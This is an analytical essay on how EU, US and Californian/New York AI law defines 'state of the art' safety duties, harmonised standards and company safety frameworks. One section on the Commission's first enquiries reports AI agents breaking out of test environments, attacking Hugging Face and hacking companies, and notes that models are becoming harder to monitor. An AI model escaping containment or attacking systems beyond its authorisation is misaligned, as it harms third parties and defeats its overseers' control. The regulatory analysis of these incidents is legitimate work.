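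*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires signatories to update their safety frameworks to keep them "at least state-of-the-art", so a company can fall behind without changing anything. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of a legal text, recognises that a signatory can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the systemic risk. A simple test may therefore be enough for a model that fails at even the easiest hacking tasks. Another recital says that a provider that achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means has advanced the state of the art.

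The third text is a more recent prohibition in the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition is unconditional if the provider intends the system for that purpose. It applies to a general image generator only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

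Recital 12 of the European Union's amendment refers to the state of the art, although the articles containing these prohibitions do not. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they both align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If the best available filter stops 99% of attempts, and users of a popular image generator make a million attempts a month, the filter would let through 10,000 images a month. The provider would have matched the state of the art, but a regulator could reasonably say that it had not reduced the likelihood enough.

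The date is unclear here too. The prohibition applies to placing a system on the market, which happens once, but the safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report later. If a competitor publishes a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts, other providers have no stated deadline for matching it.

A recital helps courts interpret an article but does not bind anyone by itself. This one matters more than usual because the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before legislators added these two prohibitions. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, therefore treats the recitals as an important source for now. The firm also thinks a provider that relied only on its terms of use would struggle to prove its safeguards adequate. The fines are the highest in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,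 whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Legislators left the phrase out of the article itself but included it in another article in the same amendment, which requires companies that use sensitive personal data to correct bias to protect that data with "state-of-the-art" security measures.

### Whose practice, at what date, and at what cost

Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures are state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. Eder and colleagues argue that providers' own practice should not decide the matter, and that academics, civil society groups and independent experts should also be able to establish a better method if their claims hold up to peer review, independent reproduction or similar checks.

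If only a handful of companies owe the duty and their common practice defines it, they can keep the requirement low by all doing little. The Future Society makes a similar point based on the Code's wording. It argues that the state of the art is meant to go beyond "best practices", which depend on what providers accept.

Relying on experts is also risky because some of the newest research findings later turn out to be wrong, and a method that worked on a small academic model may fail on a much larger one. Experts also disagree. For example, the two reviews of faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro reached different results. A regulator that waits for experts to agree will end up applying something like the lowest German level, "generally accepted rules of technology".

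Eder and colleagues would count a measure as state of the art only if it is available, proportionate and verifiable. "Available" means technically feasible for providers to adopt, and "verifiable" means open to independent scrutiny. These criteria can conflict. If the university publishes its networks in full, anyone can check the test, but developers may train models on the answers and ruin it. The Future Society allows for partial disclosure in such cases, which protects the test but lets fewer people verify it.

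The memo recommends that the AI Office assess new methods, with help from a panel of independent scientists, and keep a register of the current state of the art. If entries were dated, the provider in the cyber example could look up in June whether the May test already counted. Without a register, a regulator judging the June release two years later would have to reconstruct what experts thought at the time, and would find it hard to ignore what everyone had learned since. But if a method counted only after officials had entered it, the register would bring back some of the delay that open clauses are supposed to avoid.

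Cost is the hardest of these issues. The Code says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the systemic risk, and The Future Society would weigh a measure's effectiveness against its burden, accepting greater cost where the risk is high or uncertain. An invented calculation shows how much this leaves open. Let c be the extra cost of the better test, q the probability that the model has a dangerous ability, r the reduction in the chance of missing it, and H the expected harm from releasing such a model unnoticed. The better test is worth its cost if

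q × r × H > c.

Suppose the old test costs €0.5 million and the new one €5 million, so c is €4.5 million. The old test misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time and the new one 5%, so r is 0.05. If q is 2%, the new test is worth it when the expected harm, H, exceeds €4.5 billion. If q is 20%, the threshold falls to €450 million. Sensible people could easily disagree about q by a factor of ten, and H is at least as uncertain. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) similarly concludes that regulators in general have no established method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate, so they have to rely more on value judgements and may demand too little or too much.

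### What signing the Code is worth

According to recital 41 of the European Union's July 2026 amendment, a company can use the Code to show compliance, but unlike the harmonised standards that support the rules on high-risk systems, the Code creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission could previously approve a code by a formal legal act, but legislators removed that power because codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. The Commission must still publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on codes that pass.

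If a company benefits from a presumption of compliance, an authority that doubts its compliance has to produce reasons against it. Signing the Code instead gives a company strong evidence, which the AI Office can weigh against other evidence. Signing may still bring practical advantages. According to William Fry, the Commission has indicated that companies that don't sign a separate code, on marking AI-generated content, may receive more requests for information.

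Signatories also have to do a lot of interpreting. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret just one of the Code's ten commitments. That commitment, Commitment 8, is about who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the company to allocate four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measure 8.2 requires adequate resources for the people who hold these responsibilities, and Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture".

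The report uses the full set of lawyers' methods to interpret this part of the Code, although this part looks like one of the easier ones because it involves no tests of models. The report considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of each provision, and general principles such as proportionality. It also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It finds that Measure 8.1 most needs clarification and provides a detailed checklist for it.

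A checklist of this kind is useful, and a provider that follows it will probably have less to fear from an inspection. But the provider also has to determine whether each evaluation is at the forefront of research, and the checklist will not show whether a test of cyber risk, for example, meets that standard.

### The Commission's first questions

The Commission could enforce the duties on the most advanced models only from 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. The month before, about 700 OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before going public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

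The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and the Commission can fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

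Requests like these could also help the AI Office work out what the state of the art is. Once several companies have explained how they isolate their test systems and which outside experts they use, officials can see whether one of them is far behind the rest. But current practice among providers is only part of the Code's definition of the state of the art.

In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained that although the companies had reported incidents, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked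 how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines for breaching these duties can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. In an open letter, civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also asked the EU to build the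 capacity to verify what providers say about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

The Commission may have to show that the Act applies before anyone argues about the state of the art. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, and these incidents happened during testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply in the test phase, but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The companies may well challenge this broad reading in court.

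If the Commission wins that argument, it will have to judge how well the companies isolated their test systems at the time of each incident. The industry has had a strong reason to improve its isolation since then. Measures that became normal in the autumn of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what a careful developer would have done in July, unless researchers had already recommended them by then.

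### Fair notice and legal certainty

One objection to these duties is that it is unfair to punish a company for breaking a rule whose content it could not have known. American lawyers call this a lack of fair notice. Two US appeals courts have addressed it in data security cases, where the level of protection the law requires also changes with technology.

FTC v. Wyndham (2015) arose after hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel group, three times and stole customers' payment card details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sued under a statute that prohibits "unfair" practices and does not mention computers. Wyndham objected that the agency had never told companies which security measures they needed. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected this defence, holding that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice that its conduct could fall within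 the statute, but not to a precise list of measures in advance. The statute requires weighing the harm to consumers against the benefits of a practice, which a company can do for itself. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had lacked firewalls at critical points and left default passwords in place. Wyndham's claim that it lacked notice was especially weak after the second break-in.

In LabMD v. FTC (2018), the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down an order to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The FTC had issued the order to LabMD, a medical laboratory, after a file-sharing program there exposed patients' data. The court assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly, but held that the order was unenforceable because it did not tell the laboratory to stop doing anything in particular. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying the order, a judge would have to hear experts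 on both sides and decide what "reasonable" meant, with penalties for contempt of court at stake.

The decisions conflict less than they seem to. Wyndham concerned whether a company could be liable under a general statute for past conduct, and the court had to decide only whether the case could proceed on the facts the FTC alleged. LabMD concerned an order governing one company's future conduct. Open wording is easier to defend in a statute than in an order, because an agency that has investigated a company for years knows enough to say exactly what that company should change, and a legislature writing for everyone does not.

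Wyndham also suggests which AI developers could win with a fair-notice defence. A provider that gives its test agents an open internet connection and checks nothing would probably lose, whatever the exact state of the art. The argument is much stronger for a provider that used a good test a month after somebody published a better one. The Third Circuit acknowledged borderline cases but did not think they made the statute invalid.

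The EU counterpart of fair notice is the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to foresee the legal consequences of what they do, especially where the rules carry penalties. EU courts still allow open terms. They consider the subject of the rule and whom it addresses, and they expect professional companies to take legal advice if necessary. The largest AI developers have their own lawyers and safety researchers, so they will struggle to persuade a court that they could not work out roughly what "state of the art" requires.

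The December prohibitions are more vulnerable to this objection because they also apply to small companies that offer image generators. During the negotiations, Finland objected, in comments published by the Council of the EU, that new prohibited practices would reduce predictability and that companies needed sufficient notice of new requirements. Companies then had a little over four months, without updated guidelines, between the amendment's publication and the start of the prohibitions. But recital 12 lists examples of safeguards, such as refusal training and output filters, so a company that has none of them cannot blame the wording.

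The Commission is not bound by American case law, but it could easily face the problem in LabMD. If it finds that a developer isolated its test systems badly, it could order the developer to bring them up to the state of the art, and the two sides would soon argue about what that means. It could instead require specific controls, such as blocking all internet access unless a person approves the connection. The developer would then know what to do, although the Commission might have to revise the order when agents found a way around those controls.

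## European harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

For high-risk AI systems, the EU tries to settle the details before anyone has to comply, using harmonised standards that committees write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk area, so from 2 December 2027 the company must manage the software's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the software accurate, robust and secure. It must also have a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures for meeting these requirements. In early December 2026, only the quality management duty had a cited standard.

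### From request to citation

The EU has relied on harmonised standards in its product laws since 1985. The European Commission set out the procedure for AI in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request from the Commission. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in 2023, before legislators had adopted the AI Act, and replaced it in 2025. The request covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements. CEN and CENELEC must report their progress every six months.

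Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, then drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, explain the law and point out problems, but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

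The committee could not simply adopt an existing international standard on quality management. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies already use to manage their AI work, for this purpose because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the AI Act's. ISO management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company could manage risks to its objectives well and still sell software that discriminates against applicants.

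When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which national bodies and other interested parties can comment. The committee normally revises the text in response, and the national bodies then formally vote on the final version. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a standard, which is still voluntary and has no special legal effect.

The Commission then assesses whether the standard meets the law's requirements, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and allow an objective check of conformity. Both criteria will be hard to meet for AI because AI tests are so unreliable, and a committee that cannot agree on a threshold may be tempted to let each provider choose its own. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official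 Journal, and the presumption begins.

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the procedure. CEN's *prEN 18286* shows that the draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after its due date. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The process took 349 days from enquiry to citation, the last 94 of them after adoption.

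### What the presumption covers

Providers that implement EN 18286 benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the duty to run a quality management system, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December. The standard's legal effect is confined to that article, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates it by announcing that the standard "changes everything".

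The legal basis for presuming conformity from a standard on Article 17 was not entirely clear. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, the technical requirements for high-risk systems, which leaves out Article 17. The July 2026 amendment refers more broadly to standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations", which fits a standard on Article 17 better.

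Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA. A company should read the annex before relying on the standard, because the standard covers more subjects than the presumption does. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice about the work of the consumer organisation ANEC, says that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The Act has separate articles on all of these. If the hiring company follows the clause on data management, authorities presume that its procedures for handling data are adequate, but not that the data are good enough.

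CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that includes part of the draft sent to enquiry, shows that "quality" can mean compliance with all the duties the Act places on providers. A provider therefore needs procedures for identifying its legal requirements and choosing technical specifications to meet them. There is no cited specification for accuracy, so the provider has to find or write one. On fundamental rights, the draft refers readers to an annex of the risk-management standard, which was then only a working draft.

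The table shows the ten areas in the Commission's request and what had become of them by early December 2026.

| Area | Article of the AI Act | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | Draft prEN 18228, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | Draft prEN 18229-1, national edition of July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft prEN 18282, national edition of July 2026 |
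| Quality of datasets | 10 | None cited |
| Information for users | 13 | None cited |
| Human oversight | 14 | None cited |
| Accuracy | 15 | None cited |
| Robustness | 15 | None cited |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | None cited |

The dates of the three drafts come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and from the Slovenian editions of *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). If the risk-management draft takes as long as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it in spring 2027, about seven months before the duties on hiring software begin.

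The other standards may well take longer. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which is about how a company organises its work, so its drafters could describe procedures without deciding how accurate a system must be. Their draft has sections on a provider's resources and its staff's competence, although the Commission's checklist says that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The Commission still cited the standard, presumably because Article 17 also concerns the company. The standards on accuracy and robustness have to specify how to measure a product, so their drafters face the difficulties of AI testing.

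### How an authority can rebut it

According to the European Commission's questions and answers page on AI standards, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which can still disprove conformity. The Commission was less careful in its reply to the Ombudsman, where it wrote that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant".

An authority investigating the hiring company could do this by showing that the company does not follow EN 18286, for example because engineers changed the ranking software without the review that its own procedures require. The company would then lose the presumption on that point. The authority could also accept that the company follows the standard but prove that its system still falls short of Article 17. This is harder because the authority has to explain what the article requires beyond a standard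 that the Commission has already assessed and approved.

Any member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If it restricts or withdraws the citation, a company can lose the presumption of conformity without having changed its procedures.

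Without a cited standard, the company has to make the whole case for its compliance itself. For accuracy, it would have to work out what Article 15 requires of ranking software, choose a way to measure accuracy, set a threshold and justify it. It could use a draft European standard or an international one as a guide, and an authority might find that persuasive, but the authority wouldn't have to presume that the company complies. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to build such a case, while a company with ten employees may copy a competitor's approach and hope it is adequate.

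A missing standard can also affect who checks the system. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, instead of having an outside body assess it. Recital 20 of the European Union's July 2026 amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this choice when the product contains a high-risk AI system. The AI Act has a similar rule for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Until suitable standards exist, providers of those systems must use an outside assessor, which costs money and depends on assessors being available.

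### Publish now, correct later

By autumn 2025, JTC 21 was so far behind schedule that CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures their technical boards adopted on 14–16 October. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for information and final comments. The drafts would then go to public enquiry as usual.

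The larger change is that a standard can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts work on immediately after publication. The committee may therefore publish a standard before it has answered known criticisms. A company that adopts the first version knows that a second is under way, but nobody can tell it how much will change.

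EN 18286 may not have taken this route. CEN's catalogue lists a formal approval vote closing on 11 June 2026, so the national bodies probably voted on it. The measures matter more for the standards still to come.

There are good reasons to publish a standard quickly. According to the recitals of the European Union's amendment, the delay in the standards and slow preparation by national authorities have placed a heavier burden on companies than legislators expected. A company with an imperfect standard at least knows what authorities will presume to be enough. It also saves money if adapting its procedures to the second version costs less than devising and defending its own method in the meantime. And people who use the first version will find faults that a committee would not have found in another year of discussion.

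The first objection to the measures is that a drafting group of already active experts will favour organisations that can afford to send somebody to meetings for years. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standardisation. According to the European Commission's reply, they share about €4.2 million a year, which covers every subject from toys to machinery. They still report that the length of the process and the cost of taking part make it difficult to contribute. For an organisation that cannot attend every meeting, a comment during the enquiry may be the main chance to change the text, but under the new measures that comment may have no effect until the second version.

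CEN and CENELEC say they consulted these organisations and call the measures exceptional and temporary. They also point out that every draft still goes through an open enquiry. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy but is less convincing on influence, because commenters have no assurance that anyone will act on their comments before companies start relying on the standard.

Rushing the text could also delay the standard. If a commenter points out that a clause on testing lets providers choose any accuracy measure, and the committee leaves the point for the next version, the Commission might refuse to cite the standard because its checklist rules out arbitrary choices. The committee would then have to revise the text anyway. With no formal vote, the Commission's assessment becomes the last check before the standard gains legal effect.

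The measures were supposed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That target looks difficult for the risk-management standard, since the draft only reached enquiry in May. EN 18286 took 255 days from enquiry to adoption, and at that pace the risk-management standard would be adopted in early 2027. Skipping the vote could shorten this, but it would leave the enquiry comments unanswered.

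### A moving start date and a fixed one

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the committee's standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to make the start date depend on when standards or other support became available. Once the Commission issued a decision confirming that adequate support existed, the duties would apply after six months to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and after twelve months to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even without a decision, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest.

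The final law dropped the link and kept the two last dates as fixed dates. The comparison below applies both designs to hiring software, using invented dates for the Commission's decision.

| Commission confirms that support is ready | Duties apply under the proposal | Duties apply under the final law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
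| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The proposal's moving date and the final law's fixed date lead to different results only if the supporting standards are ready early. In that case, the proposal would have applied the duties and protected the public sooner. If the standards are late, companies would have been no better off under the proposal, because both versions delay the duties only until December 2027.

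The fixed date is much easier to plan for. The hiring company has known since late July 2026 that it has about sixteen months. Under the proposal it might have had only six months' notice, which is little time to build a quality management system, retest a product and retrain staff. It would also have had to watch for a decision that depended on the Commission's view of what support was "adequate". A company could have argued in court that the support was inadequate and so the duties had not begun.

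A moving date also gives some of the people writing the standards a reason to delay them. Many of the experts in JTC 21 work for companies that will have to comply with the duties, and each month the standards were late would have given those companies more time. The proposal limited this risk by letting the Commission rely on other forms of support and by setting final dates that would have applied regardless. A fixed date removes the incentive as long as people believe it will hold. The EU has already postponed the duties once because standards were missing, so a company might reasonably wonder whether it will do so again.

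The strongest argument for the moving date is that it is unfair for a state to promise companies a practical way to comply and then enforce the duty before providing one. The final law's only answer is Recital 40 of the European Union's amendment, which says that the Commission should ensure that support measures are in place "in due time". The recital sets no consequence for failure, so if the standard on accuracy is missing on 2 December 2027, the hiring company must still meet Article 15. The amendment gives some relief to systems on the market before the duties apply, as long as their design does not change significantly.

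Makers of regulated products have more time but depend on more documents. The Commission is supposed to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws, such as the law on medical devices. These standards will build on the cited AI standards, most of which do not exist yet. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where an existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's duties. A manufacturer that starts preparing now could therefore spend money meeting a requirement that later turns out not to apply to its product.

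### If a standard is missing or inadequate

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" as a substitute for harmonised standards. These are technical requirements that the Commission writes itself and puts into force by a legal act. Following them creates a presumption of conformity, as following a cited standard does. The Commission may adopt them only in certain cases, such as when the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver a standard that does not satisfy the request.

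In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications for the AI Act. The Commission valued the standards process because the resulting standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. In the meantime, it could issue guidance to fill the gaps.

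Guidance is quicker to produce but protects companies less, because it creates no presumption of conformity and a court can disagree with it. It still has practical value, since an authority would find it awkward to penalise a company for following the Commission's own advice. Detailed guidance will be more useful. The hiring company could copy the method from a worked example of how to test ranking software for errors that affect some groups of applicants more than others, but it would gain nothing from a guideline that just repeats that accuracy must be "appropriate".

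The amendment sets deadlines for some of this guidance. The Commission must publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027. Guidance on the plan for monitoring a system after its release, including a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring company's duties begin. The draft of EN 18286 already has a section on monitoring after release, so a company that bases its procedures on the standard may have to adjust them when the template appears.

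Common specifications would give companies more certainty, and the Commission could write them without waiting for a committee to agree. But it would need technical staff, and it would be writing rules that its own AI Office helps enforce. It would also face the same measurement problems as JTC 21, and writing a number into a legal act would not solve them.

### Private drafting of public law

Private organisations write harmonised standards, which affect companies and citizens. The Court of Justice of the EU has had to rule on the legal status of these standards.

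*James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from cracks in the floors and walls of a youth centre in Dublin. The builder had bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to put under the floors, and the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. Their contract referred to an Irish standard that implemented a European harmonised one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret such a standard. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it and following it is voluntary.

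The court also accepted that a manufacturer can prove compliance by means other than the standard, and held that the European standard did not bind the Irish courts on how the builder had to prove a breach of contract. The presumption of conformity may therefore be of limited use to a company when a customer sues it for breach of contract, even if it helps the company with a regulator.

For AI providers, the judgment means that the Court of Justice has final authority over how the standards JTC 21 writes are interpreted. If the hiring company and an authority disagree about a clause in EN 18286, a national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. That interpretation will apply across the EU and may differ from what the drafters intended.

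The judgment also increased the Commission's responsibility. The court relied on the Commission's role in initiating, managing and monitoring the making of harmonised standards. The Commission accepts that it must monitor the process in detail and check the results before citation. It has since adopted new guidance for its officials and now publishes citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. But it maintains that it may not interfere with the technical content while CEN and CENELEC are drafting. Unelected experts therefore make the first decision about where to set a threshold, although the Commission can reject the finished standard.

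*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose after two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell the standards. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged this in an October decision on standards for medical devices.

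EN 18286 has been part of EU law since its citation, so anyone can ask the Commission for a copy. This is less convenient than free publication, and standards sellers still sell the document. A job applicant who wants to know what procedures the hiring company should have followed has to know that the standard exists and how to request it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Neither judgment settled who may see how a standard was made. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of consultants on the committee, and the minutes of meetings. The Ombudsman opened the case that September with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

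The European Commission replied that, in a survey within JTC 21, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. This is some evidence against the complaint, but it is not conclusive, because the Commission admits that it has no official statistics and a head count does not show who writes the drafts or attends every meeting. The Commission also defended industry's role, because companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

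The Commission argued that the 2024 judgment on access to documents does not apply to drafts, agendas and minutes, because a standard has legal effects only after citation. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that the responsible department did not hold the agendas, the minutes or a list of affiliations. Five AI Office officials have access to the committee's online folders, but these name only the national body that appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who took part.

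The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in seeing minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the legal means the Commission has to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

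On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to do so. To get a binding decision on the minutes, somebody would probably have to request them, be refused and go to court.

Openness also affects how well companies can comply. When a clause is ambiguous, the minutes may show which meaning the committee intended and which alternatives it rejected. A large developer with an employee on JTC 21 already knows this, while the hiring company has only the published text. The Commission could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the committee to publish its reasons for the main choices in each standard, without naming individual experts. If JTC 21 also published a list of any enquiry comments it has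 put off until the next version, companies could see which clauses are most likely to change.

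## Company safety frameworks that the law makes binding

California passed SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, without waiting for a standards committee. The law lets each large developer write its own safety framework and requires the developer to follow it, but the developer can also rewrite the framework later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules for such models.

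### How SB 53 works

*California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

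The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security, outside assessment and the risks of using its own models internally. For most topics the law sets no minimum level of protection. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not require audits.

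The first of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name specific ones, so a developer could build its framework on NIST's risk management framework, on ISO/IEC 42001, or mostly on its own methods with a few borrowed practices. This avoids the EU's problem of waiting for a particular standard, and developers in California can adopt a new one without an amendment to the law. But the state has little basis for objecting if a developer adopts the least demanding standard it can find.

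Most of a developer's binding obligations come from its own framework. Suppose the provider in the cyber example promises in its framework not to release any model that breaks into more than eight of the fifty simulated networks. SB 53 does not mention simulated networks, but releasing a model that broke into nine would violate the law. If the provider had promised only to "consider" the score, the same release would probably be lawful. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making precise promises than by making vague ones.

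The developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time without approval. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or set any test for the justification.

A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework could avoid a penalty for claiming to comply but still be liable for failing to comply.

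Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a release that breaches the framework for three months might be one violation or about ninety. Because much of the evidence will be inside the company, SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks from retaliation if they report violations to the Attorney General.

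### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then rewrote it to resemble California's SB 53. The table compares SB 53 with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics |
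| Standards the developer must use | None named | None named |
| Material changes | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Publish with a justification within 30 days |
| Misleading statements about compliance | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
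| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York has a somewhat better argument than California against a developer that covers a topic in two sentences, because its Act includes the words "in detail." The larger difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act, and may consider requiring developers to publish more information. California gave no agency a comparable power over frameworks. New York's office probably could not use its power to set a limit on cyber capability, because the Act's duties are mostly about transparency.

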